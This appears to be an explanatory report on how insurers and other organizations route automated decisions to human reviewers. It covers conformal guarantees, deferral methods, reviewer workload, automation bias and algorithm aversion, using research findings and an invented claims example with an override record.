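The guarantee also doesn't apply to the automated decisions alone. When a claim keeps both answers, one of them must be correct, so it never counts as a miss. If 60% of claims keep both answers, all the misses fall among the other 40%, and a quarter of those automated decisions could be wrong without breaking the 90% guarantee.

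*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) addresses this by first selecting the cases in which the model is confident enough, then calibrating only on past cases that pass the same selection. The selection has to treat old and new cases alike, because they are no longer exchangeable if the insurer sets the selection threshold from old cases alone. One version of the method recalculates the threshold with each new case included, which preserves an exact guarantee. The other reuses a fixed threshold, which is quicker and slightly more cautious. Both versions met their targets on two benchmark datasets.

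The argument fails when the data shift. Suppose the insurer calibrates its system in spring, mostly on collisions, and a hailstorm in July brings in thousands of dented roofs. These claims come from a different source than the spring claims, so their scores are no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the spring ranking. The cut-off is still 0.70, and nothing in the procedure shows that the error rate has doubled. New policy wording or a new fraud ring can have the same effect. So can calibrating on files that reviewers saw, because those files were unusual to begin with.

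Singh and colleagues recommend methods that adjust the cut-offs as results come in. An insurer can adjust them only as fast as it learns which decisions were correct, and for many denied claims it may never find out.

### How many reviews the guarantee costs

In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, separate cut-offs sent 38.3% of cases to a person. A more cautious version sent 71.9%, which few insurers would have enough staff to review.

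The researchers counted a false alarm as 1 unit of cost and a missed rare case as 10. With reviews at 0.5 units each, they report an average cost of 0.313 per case for the cautious version, compared with 0.510 for a cost-tuned threshold without review. But in their overall comparison, the same tuned threshold costs only 0.340. Against that lower figure the saving disappears, because reviewing 71.9% of cases at 0.5 units each would cost an average of 0.36 per case before counting any errors.

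The gains also varied by dataset. They were 13.6% for loan defaults and 65.3% for the truck component, both relative to the tuned threshold.

An insurer can calculate its break-even cost per review by dividing the losses avoided by the number of reviews. In the invented example, 800 reviews remove about 64 errors of $1,900 each, which avoids roughly $121,000 in losses, or about $150 per review. Even a two-hour review at $60 an hour would therefore pay for itself, provided that it was no less accurate.

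The benchmark's main cost results assume that reviewers make no mistakes. When Singh and colleagues allowed for mistakes, the savings lasted only while reviewers were wrong in fewer than 18% of cases, a figure specific to their datasets and prices. A single error rate can also mislead, since the invented reviewers leave 7% of the 800 files wrong but miss 30% of the errors they were meant to find.

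### Better routing without better prediction

A system can get better at choosing which cases to hand over without getting better at deciding them. Saka, who works at a legal AI company, tested this by predicting from the facts of 1,000 European Court of Human Rights judgments whether the Court had found a violation. Elaborate ways of combining the evidence did not improve the ranking of cases, which kept a score of about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

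Saka then recalibrated the scores and set a separate threshold for each outcome. The thresholds had to keep the error rate among automated cases below 5% with statistical confidence.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share | 29.1% | 14.0% |
| Accuracy of automated decisions | 85.9% | 96.8% |
| Wrong automated decisions, as a share of all cases | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| Errors sent to a person | 72.1% | 96.3% |

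Part of this improvement comes from automating less. Sending a random 71% of cases to review would catch about 71% of the errors, so the untuned system did barely better than random selection. The tuned system reviewed 86% of cases and caught 96% of errors, a real gain but smaller than it appears in the table. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 89.8% of all cases.

For the rarer outcome, no violation, the 5% limit failed in 46% of the trial runs because there were too few such cases to calibrate on. An insurer that wants to certify its denials faces the same problem. If it checks 50 denials and finds none wrong, the true error rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence.

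Saka also suggests a cascade to save money. A cheap model handles the clear cases, a language model reads the uncertain ones, and a person gets any that are still uncertain. The experiment did not test the cascade.

### When reviewers run out of time

An insurer can't add staff within a given week, but the flagging rule assumes that it can buy as many review hours as it needs at a fixed price.

Suppose two reviewers each have 120 hours a month for flagged claims. Together they can handle 960 files a month, so 800 flags take up 83% of those hours. Singh and colleagues' basic condition is that flagged cases must arrive more slowly than the reviewers can finish them. If the flagged share rises from 8% to 10% after a storm, 1,000 files arrive each month and the backlog grows by 40. If one reviewer goes on leave in a normal month, the backlog grows by 320. Some customers wait even when there is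 enough capacity on average, because claims arrive in bursts.

When time is short, the insurer should rank files by how much money a review is likely to save. Sorting by probability alone would put a file with a 20% chance of a $500 error (an expected loss of $100) ahead of one with an 8% chance of a $20,000 error (an expected loss of $1,600).

Singh and colleagues propose raising the error allowance when the queue fills up, which reduces deferrals but weakens the guarantee. After a hailstorm, this would relax the controls just when the model has the least data on the kind of claims coming in. Borrowing adjusters from another line of insurance would be safer, if any are free.

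### Choosing the case and the reviewer together

Sending reviewers the cases in which the model is least confident does not account for whether they would decide those cases more accurately. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative, learning to defer, which compares the model's likely error with the reviewer's.

For example, the software might have a 30% chance of being wrong about a car because the photographs are blurred. An adjuster working from the same photographs may be wrong just as often, so review would not help. For the thatched house, the software might have a 20% chance of being wrong and an adjuster who knows thatch only 5%. A confidence rule sends the car claim to a person first, whereas learning to defer sends the house claim and can also choose the right adjuster if there are several.

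To train such a system, developers penalize it for the model's errors on the cases it keeps. On the cases it defers, they penalize it for the reviewer's errors and add a fixed charge for the reviewer's time. Leitão and colleagues identify several obstacles to using the early versions:

- They need a human decision on every training case, whereas a team of fraud analysts may see only 5% of cases.
- If developers train the model and the deferral rule together, the model may stop learning about the cases it defers. It then has no useful advice to give the reviewer and can't take over if the reviewer is ill.
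- They ignore capacity. If one analyst is better than her colleagues at everything, she gets every case.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method meant to remove these obstacles. One model estimates whether an application is fraudulent. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly, and its training requires only one analyst's decision per past case. An optimization program then distributes a whole batch of alerts to keep the expected cost of errors low without exceeding any analyst's capacity.

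The researchers tested DeCCaF on alerts from a synthetic set of one million bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% and beat a rival deferral method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an honest applicant cost very little, it did no better than assigning alerts at random, and estimates of which analysts would be right were worse than chance.

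The nine analysts were synthetic too. A formula set how often each one erred, based on the details of the application and the fraud model's score. Real adjusters also get tired, learn and talk to each other. The experiment fixed the shares in advance, at about a tenth of the alerts for each analyst and a tenth for the software, so it tested who should get which alert but not how many should go to people.

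*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, was less encouraging. The team created 50 synthetic analysts and varied how many were absent, how much each could handle and how many cases arrived in a batch. They set capacity per batch because a workload that is balanced over a month can still overload an analyst on a particular day.

In the test with a mixed team, the software alone had an error cost of 918. A simple method reduced this to between 746 and 768 by automatically rejecting the highest-scoring applications and assigning the next highest at random to analysts. Two methods that tried to match cases to analysts did slightly worse, at 765 to 790. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show which analysts tended to miss them. Matching did help with teams whose behaviour was easier to predict,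 such as those whose analysts mostly followed the model's score.

This suggests that an insurer should get the threshold right first and add matching to individual reviewers later, if at all. In DeCCaF, the second model learned from about 2,900 decisions per analyst. A claims reviewer who handles 480 files a month would need six months to produce that many, and the insurer would also have to find out which of her decisions were right. The insurer can make obvious matches without a model, such as sending cases involving thatched roofs to a reviewer who knows thatch.

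Matching can also distort how an insurer judges its staff. If the best reviewer gets the hardest files, her error rate may be higher than her colleagues'. In the DeCCaF paper, Alves and colleagues propose occasionally giving every reviewer randomly chosen cases, which makes the comparison fair and provides data for retraining.

### Including the reviewer in the estimate

An insurer that is choosing between two systems will usually compare how accurate they are alone. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose comparing the reliability of the software and its reviewers together:

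reliability = s × a + (1 − s) × h

Here s is the automated share, a is the accuracy of the automated decisions, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. For the invented insurer, s is 92%, a is 99.1% and h is 93%, which gives a reliability of 98.6%. The other 1.4% of cases are the 136 remaining errors.

The team, most of whom work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, applied this to 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audits. A typical audit question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two systems were almost equally accurate alone, GPT-5.4 at 72.8% and Sonnet 5 at 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability required a person to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Because their accuracy is so similar, the difference comes mainly from how well each system's stated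 confidence identifies its errors. Over 10,000 cases, GPT-5.4 would require 960 more reviews, or 240 hours at 15 minutes each.

READY also has an evaluator choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on cases that were not used to choose it. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval meets the target, so it can fail even when the estimate itself is above the target. For example, if the invented insurer set a target of 98.5%, its estimate of 98.6% would not be enough. Even if it verified the outcome of all 10,000 claims, the lower limit would be just under 98.5%.

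The value of h is the hardest to establish. An evaluator can either measure it or assume it. Chatrath and colleagues warn that h may change with the threshold, because a more selective system may leave reviewers with harder cases. The 93% at 800 flags may therefore not hold at 400. If the evaluator assumes h, the result is valid only under that assumption, so READY also reports the lowest h at which the system would still pass.

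Statistical margins aside, the invented insurer's target of 98.5% allows 150 errors a month. The unflagged claims account for 80 of them, so the reviewers can get at most 70 of their 800 files wrong. They must therefore get at least 91% right, compared with the software's 85% alone on the same files.

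## How well people correct a machine's output

The hypothetical insurer needs reviewers who reach the right decision on at least 91% of its 800 flagged files. Whether real people could do that depends on how often they correct a wrong output and how often they overturn a sound one. Most of the evidence comes from outside insurance, and the results range from encouraging to poor.

### Adjusting ordinary and unusual cases alike

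In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust an algorithm's predictions when some cases are unlike the data it learned from. The study took place online rather than in a claims department. An algorithm may err more on these outliers, so a good reviewer changes its predictions a lot for them and only slightly for ordinary cases. The researchers expected people to adjust both by similar amounts, which they call naive adjusting.

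Suppose an image model's estimates are $100 too low for common cars and $1,000 too low for rare ones. An adjuster who has noticed that the estimates run low might add $400 to all of them. Her figures would then be $300 too high for common cars and $600 too low for rare ones. If she saw only one kind of car, she could learn the right amount to add.

In the first experiment, people who saw a mix of ordinary cases and outliers ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind. In a second experiment, warning participants when a case was an outlier reduced this deviation by an average of 35%. An endorsement, which told them when a case was ordinary, reduced it by 28%, and the two messages together reduced it by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages also helped with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

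People given a mixture of cases miss by 2.43 to 2.76 times as much as people given a single kind. If the 49% reduction from one experiment carried over to the other, both messages together would lower that to between 1.24 and 1.41 times, which would remove most of the extra error but not all of it.

Claims reviewers nearly always see a mix of typical and unusual claims, so an insurer that already computes outlier scores has a reason to show them to reviewers as well as use them for routing. Endorsements are riskier than warnings because they show only that the input resembles the training data, and software can still get an ordinary input wrong. For example, the driver's statement about food deliveries would probably have received an endorsement.

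Without such messages, people may even trust a machine more where it is weaker. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which people relied on a model more for cases unlike its training data, although it performed worse on them.

A warning can also describe a whole group of cases. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested descriptions of how accurate an AI was on particular kinds of case. Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. The descriptions could raise accuracy, both by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was better. Interactive explanations, which let users explore the AI's output, had less effect in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive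 Explanations* (2021). People found the AI more useful, but their decisions improved little, and the explanations may have reinforced their existing biases.

### Child-protection workers with a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts removal from home reaches 18, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation. For a time, a fault fed wrong values into the calculation, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low.

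De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 calls on which a screener had a real choice. The screeners responded to the software. They still sent about 45% of all calls for investigation, but among calls whose correct score was in the approval range, that share rose from 58% to 71%.

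They did not follow wrong scores blindly, though. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations mostly supported their decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in that range.

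Screeners had more trouble with scores that were too high. When the software wrongly placed a call in the approval range, they still sent it for investigation 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all calls in that range. Below the top scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct an overstated risk. This would matter for a fraud model, where an overstated score sends an honest customer to an investigator.

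The screeners may never have noticed that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which contained the correct history, so they may have relied on those instead. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that these screeners had learned the job before the software arrived, and that newer staff might do worse. Many of the errors were small, and the fault did not affect families at random.

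A randomized trial in another American county avoids that last problem, but it was designed to answer a different question. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) gave child-protection teams of about five people access to a similar score for a random selection of reported families (N = 4,681). The teams could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury than the control group. A combined index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small average change, and the benefit reached the worst-harmed 1% of children. The teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall.

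The teams' notes suggest that the improvement came about because the score drew attention to information the model lacked, such as a recent change in the household. It did not come from following the score, since high-scoring children received no more investigations than before. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

In the trial, workers with the software did better than workers without it. For legal and practical reasons, the trial could not include a group in which the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that such a group would have done worse than the workers with the software, but this estimate comes from modelling rather than from the randomized comparison.

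### Accepting too much

Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An adjuster might overlook an obvious fraud, for example, because its score was low. It can also lead to errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The adjuster makes this kind of error if she refuses the driver's claim because the summary mentions food deliveries, even though the full statement is a click away.

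De-Arteaga and colleagues review the research on how well people correct a machine's output, much of which concerns pilots in automated cockpits. Difficult tasks and time pressure may make people rely too heavily on decision aids, while having to explain a decision to others makes them more careful.

A more accurate machine can also lead reviewers to check less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a reviewer who can either accept the machine's answer or spend effort finding the right one. If she gains 1 from a correct decision and loses C by making the effort, she checks only when the machine's chance of being wrong is greater than C.

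When C = 0.1, she checks an answer that is 80% likely to be right, and because her checks never fail in the model, the final decision is always correct. If the machine improves to 92%, she stops checking, and only 92% of final decisions are correct. This drop in accuracy depends on her being a nearly perfect checker. If her checks succeeded 91% of the time, the better machine would raise accuracy from 91% to 92%. In either case she is acting sensibly from her own point of view, because checking takes her effort and most of the harm from an error falls on the customer.

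Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested the applicants, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI. Recruiters with an AI knew how accurate it was, and everyone received feedback on the first 12 applications.

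After excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, Dell'Acqua analysed 5,184 decisions. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI and followed its advice more often. They also scored worse on a ten-point measure that combined the decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. They made fewer correct decisions too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

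The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls these results "clear and striking", which seems too strong. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI, and those with the perfect AI did best. Experienced recruiters gained most from the 75% AI, but with the perfect AI they did worse than novices because they overruled it more. An insurer shouldn't buy a worse model on this evidence, but it should expect reviewers to check less when it installs a better one. Experienced reviewers may also react differently from the rest.

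### Rejecting too much

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe experiments in which people knowingly gave up accuracy to keep some control over the result. They also report that reliance falls when people see the same mistake repeatedly.

Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a correct answer exists and a person could in principle find it, and algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best model is often wrong. If the pattern holds in insurance, an adjuster assessing damage is more likely to accept the machine's output too often, and an underwriter predicting losses is more likely to reject it too often. But the pattern may partly reflect which jobs researchers chose to study.

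People seem more likely to reject a system's output when the reasons given for it are vague. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (2022), auditors' judgments showed signs of algorithm aversion when a system gave a less specific explanation. An underwriter may react similarly if the software reports "elevated property risk" instead of "two burst pipes in three years."

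People are not always averse to algorithms. In Antoniou (2025), *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, people who evaluated answers to economic questions did not systematically favour the human ones. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* reports that describing a task differently can reduce people's reluctance to delegate it to an AI.

### Loan specialists and a simplified score

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, ran the experiment in finance that most closely parallels insurance underwriting. They asked 149 American loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, with an average of 12 years in the field, to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. They knew which borrowers had repaid on time and paid participants $0.10 for each correct decision.

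The specialists saw either no AI output, the AI's full score for the chance of repayment, or only whether the score was above a cut-off. The cut-off was randomly set at 30%, 50% or 70%. In theory, 50% was the best cut-off, because someone who knew only the AI's score would switch from denying to approving at that point.

With the 50% cut-off, the specialists were 6 percentage points more accurate than without AI. Compared with using the full score, they were 4 points more accurate and took about 7% less time per decision. The full score therefore improved accuracy by only about 2 points over no AI.

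People can decide better with less information. Suppose the AI gives a 55% chance of repayment, and a specialist who has read the same application puts it at 40%. The AI has already taken into account everything behind her estimate, so she should approve the loan. If she instead treats the two figures as independent evidence and starts from even odds, she arrives at about 45% and denies it. If she is told only that the AI's score is "above 50%", the score could be 55% or 95%, so she gives it more weight and approves the loan.

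In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring also says that people fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. He suggests training AI tools to focus on what the person isn't already looking at.

The average gain of 4 points closed 40% of the gap to ideal use of the information, which leaves the specialists about 6 points short. Men and women did about equally well without AI, but men gained nearly four times as much from it. Specialists with less time in the industry did worse without AI and improved more with it.

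For an insurer, the main limitation is that the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI lacked. Their best strategy was to follow it every time, so the experiment tested how to get people to defer to the AI, not how to help them catch its mistakes. An adjuster who has spoken to the garage may know something the AI doesn't, and should sometimes overrule it. The simplified signal would also hide from her that the score was 55%, which is a good reason to check more carefully.

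### Reviewer and machine compared with either alone

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, help show how typical these findings are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

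"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of answers, as a reviewer does when paying or refusing a claim, the shortfall was 0.27. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference.

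Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

They illustrate this with an experiment that appears to be Cabrera and colleagues'. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks.

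| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

These figures set lower limits on the two rates the invented insurer had to assume. With the birds, accuracy rose by 17 points although the AI was wrong on only 27% of cases, so people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by 4 points, so people must have wrongly changed at least 5% of the AI's correct answers. The insurer assumed that its reviewers would correct 70% of errors and wrongly overturn 3% of sound decisions, which is optimistic but not absurd if they are better at the work than the software.

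The same team has since built *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a version that AI agents keep up to date. It covers 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining people with AI evidently remains a problem even though AI has become more capable.

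Unlike the earlier analysis, the newer one found larger gains over people alone where the AI gave explanations. It also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In a claim, for example, the software might check dates and limits while the adjuster decides whether an exclusion applies. Both findings are associations across experiments that differed in many other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

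Where the law allows only a physician to issue a denial, an insurer cannot use software alone, even if it is the better of the two. The relevant comparison is then between a physician with software and a physician without it, and both analyses favour using the software.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference depends on whether the reviewer has information that the machine lacks. The call screeners had heard the caller, and the child-protection teams could consider the family's present circumstances. The loan specialists had only part of the AI's information. An adjuster who sees only the photographs and summary given to the software is in much the same position as the loan specialists, while one who can also phone the garage or read the driver's original statement is closer to the screeners.

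How often the machine is wrong also affects how carefully people check it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters checked less when the AI was wrong on 15% of applications than when it was wrong on 25%. The invented insurer's software is wrong on 2% of all claims but 15% of the 800 flagged ones, so someone who reviews claims at random has far less reason to stay alert than someone who reviews flagged claims. Good flagging may therefore make reviewers more careful as well as save time, though Dell'Acqua's experiment did not test this.

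Time pressure makes people more likely to accept a machine's output, but the effect also depends on how much each person has to do in the time available. The child-protection teams had only minutes for each family. One member looked up records while another took notes, and the score may have saved them some of the search through the family's history. A lone adjuster with the same few minutes would have to do all of this herself.

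Feedback is harder to provide in insurance than in an experiment. The recruiters learned at once whether each of their first 12 decisions was right. A reviewer who wrongly confirms a denial will probably not hear about it unless the customer appeals, so she can keep trusting a faulty system, or distrusting a good one, for years.

Most trials are also poorly designed to show how behaviour changes with use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed such changes. Over time, users may accept more of the software's output, start ignoring alerts because there are too many, or learn when to trust it.

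Wang and Baiocchi split the overall effect into an immediate effect and a habituation effect. Suppose reviewers without outlier warnings correct 50 of every 100 wrong outputs. With warnings, they correct 70 on the first day but only 55 after six months of daily use. The immediate effect is +20, the habituation effect is −15, and the lasting gain is 5. If the warnings then fail and the reviewers correct only 45 on their own, they have also lost some skill. A single-session experiment can measure the first-day gain but not what remains after six months.

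### Evidence from insurance staff

Little of this research involved people who work in insurance. Benk, Weibel and Ferrario (2022), in *Creative Uses of AI Systems and their Explanations*, interviewed 14 employees of a Swiss insurer and watched five of them (four case handlers and a case manager) use software that sorts claims based on a written description. All but one of the five wrongly believed that it worked by matching keywords. Some changed how they wrote to help it, for example by putting the keyword first.

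The handlers did not see themselves as the final check on the AI's output. One said it was "no problem if the output is wrong" because the claim managers would adjust it. Another did not trust the AI at all but trusted colleagues to finish the case correctly. That works as long as the colleagues check, but a claim manager might assume that the handler already has. All five liked the idea of explanations, but some said they wouldn't have time to read one for every case.

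Claims adjusters elsewhere seem to dislike their AI tools. TechSpot reports an analysis by Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, in which 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, the highest share of any occupation examined. Many complained of having to fix the software's mistakes. People with strong complaints are more likely to write reviews, and an adjuster who resents a system may still accept most of its output when tired. Neither the interviews nor the reviews show how many wrong outputs staff corrected or how many correct ones they overturned, so an insurer would have to measure both rates on its own files.

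## Setting up the review so that a reviewer can overturn a decision

People correct software best when they have information it lacks and time to use it. Both depend largely on how the insurer sets up the review. A hypothetical claim can illustrate this setup step by step.

A homeowner returns from a week's holiday to a flooded kitchen. He claims $7,210 for the floor and cabinets and $90 for a pipe fitting that the plumber replaced under the sink. His policy covers sudden water damage, even if a worn part caused it, but excludes the worn part itself and any damage from a slow leak. The deductible is $500. Software detects dark marks on the floorboards in his photographs, finds the words "old fitting" on the plumber's invoice, and proposes to deny the whole claim as "gradual wear". Its confidence is 0.61, and the insurer sends every proposed denial below 0.70 to a reviewer before sending a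 letter.

### From the flag to the customer's letter

The file should go to someone who knows water damage and whose payment limit covers the claim. A motor adjuster may not know that a slow leak tends to rot wood, while a sudden one leaves it wet but sound. But the file may have to wait if the insurer has only two such people. Specialists can also fall into habits. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, suggests rotating staff across tasks for that reason. Rotating a property adjuster among water, fire and storm claims would keep most of her expertise in use.

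Sometimes the customer's situation matters more than the type of damage. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a company's draft standard for recording work shared by people and AI systems, gives the example of a British driver who mentions that he crashed on the way to his mother's funeral. The software marks him as vulnerable, and a senior handler must take the file within four hours, however small the claim.

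The reviewer of the kitchen claim then opens the original photographs, the invoice and the policy, along with the reason for the flag. The reason saves time because it shows her what is in doubt, but it can also influence what she looks for. She is more likely to look for wear if the reason is "possible gradual wear" than if it is "cause of damage uncertain".

The insurer must also decide whether the reviewer judges the claim before or after she sees the software's answer. EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) notes that seeing the answer later can reduce automation bias and make people think harder about the case, and suggests the method for work that isn't urgent. If a first judgment adds five minutes to each of the invented insurer's 800 monthly reviews, it adds about 67 hours of work a month. A reviewer may also stick to her first answer when the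 software is right. As a compromise, the insurer could ask for a first judgment on every large denial and on a random fifth of the other files.

Hiding the system's decision from the reviewer doesn't work if she can guess it, and she can if she only receives denials. This is another reason to mix some approvals into her queue.

She writes "probably sudden, check timing" and then sees the proposed denial. Comparing the two answers is most useful if she looks for the exact point where they differ, which here is how long the water had been running. She asks the homeowner for his daily water meter readings. They show almost no use for the first five days of his holiday and about 1,500 gallons a day after that. A slow leak would have shown up as small, steady use over months. Photographs from when he bought the house three years earlier show the same dark marks on the floor.

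The reviewer can now confirm the denial, change it, pass the file to someone else or ask for more evidence. Asking for evidence settled this case, but such requests can also delay a decision indefinitely, so each one needs a deadline. She decides to pay. The software correctly identified the fitting as worn out, but it wrongly applied the exclusion to all the damage the fitting caused. The homeowner is owed $7,210 minus the $500 deductible, or $6,710.

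After she records her reason, the change has to reach every system that holds the old decision. The denial letter may already be in a print queue, and the claims history may list a slow leak, which could raise his price at renewal. If one entry updates all these systems at once, nobody has to remember to update each one, but a mistaken override also reaches them all at once. Holding the payment for a day gives someone time to compare it with the record. The letter needs a new explanation of the $90 and the $500, because a denial template would still mention gradual wear.

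### The override record, field by field

The fields below follow the example record in CHAP, in plain words and with entries for the kitchen claim.

| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Record and case | Override 1 on claim W-2041 | Connects the change to the file |
| Reviewer | Name of the property adjuster | Identifies who decided |
| Original output | "Deny: gradual wear", with a digital fingerprint | Preserves what she changed; the fingerprint exposes later tampering |
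| Underlying decision | Cover for the kitchen damage | Ties together all versions of the same decision |
| Same decision in substance? | No | Separates a new decision from a better-worded old one |
| Changes | "Deny" to "pay"; $0 to $6,710; "gradual wear" to "sudden leak" | Shows each difference |
| Result | Pay $6,710; fitting excluded; deductible applied | Gives the final decision in full |
| Reason | Meter shows sudden flow; floor marks are older; wear exclusion covers only the fitting | Lets someone else check her reasoning |
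| Tags | Cause of damage; exclusion too broad | Allows a search for similar cases |
| Policy references | Water damage cover; wear exclusion | Shows which terms she applied |
| Time | 14 May, 10:42 | Fixes the order of events |

An insurer should also record the reviewer's first judgment, the evidence she used, and the dates of the payment and the letter. Her reason needs enough detail for a colleague to disagree with it, so "Customer is right" would be too vague.

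The question about substance is worth asking because, as Shahid and colleagues explain, if reviewers mostly refine the output, the software reaches the right decision but expresses it badly, whereas frequent substitutions mean that its decisions are poor. The draft standard doesn't define the boundary between a refinement and a substitution. If an adjuster raises the junction driver's estimate from $1,900 to $2,600, one insurer might call that a refinement and another a new decision. A simple rule would be to count any change in what the customer receives as a new decision.

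No record can prove that a person thought about the case. Shahid and colleagues list approval without reading as one of the problems their standard does not address.

### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

The adjuster could overturn the denial because several conditions held at once. The EDPS lists four, drawn from research by Sterz and colleagues: the reviewer has the means to intervene, has the relevant information, is free to use her own judgment, and intends to protect the people affected. In a claims department, this means that reviewers have authority, time, information and competence, and are not penalized for disagreeing.

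The reviewer's job description has to give her the authority to overturn decisions, and her payment limit has to exceed $6,710. The EDPS checklist also calls for her to be able to halt the whole system without reprisal when she suspects a general fault. To give her enough time, it suggests limiting her workload per shift and giving her no other tasks during reviews. She also needs more information than the software had. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch regulator expects assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, as the adjuster did with the meter readings.

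Reviewers need to understand both the subject of the claim, such as plumbing leaks, and the software. The EDPS recommends training them on real examples of the system's failures, citing research in which this reduced automation bias. Reviewers also need to be confident that nobody will penalize them for an override, a need that Data Protection Report, a legal blog, described as early as 2019.

British draft guidance from 2026 sets similar expectations, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The regulator's impact assessment, ICO (2026), mentions evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

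### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The TechDispatch lists twelve assumptions that make organizations too confident in human oversight. Its cases come from fields such as aviation, medicine and welfare, so the insurance examples here are invented.

| Mistaken assumption | How it could fail at an insurer |
|---|---|
| The system will work in the conditions its designers expected | A repair model trained on daylight photographs receives pictures taken at night in the rain |
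| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Software confidently prices a thatched house because nobody built a check for unfamiliar roofs |
| Automation does not influence people's judgment | An underwriter who would have charged $900 sees the system's $1,400 and settles on $1,300 |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | A team leader approves each day's refusals as a single list |
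| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An adjuster may raise an estimate by $200, but the garage's bill is $700 higher |
| People and machines work better together | An adjuster alters good estimates for common cars and accepts bad ones for rare cars |
| Reviewers have suitable tools for an override | Approval takes one click, while a change requires a form from another department |
| Explanations improve oversight | A fraud flag cites "three earlier claims", and nobody notices that two belong to a namesake |
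| Oversight can make up for a poor system | An insurer launches a model that misreads handwritten invoices and expects adjusters to fix each one |
| Reviewers know what to do | A new underwriter isn't sure whether she may change a price or only report it |
| Reviewers are able to do it | After 35 sound decisions in a row, a tired reviewer misses a forged invoice |
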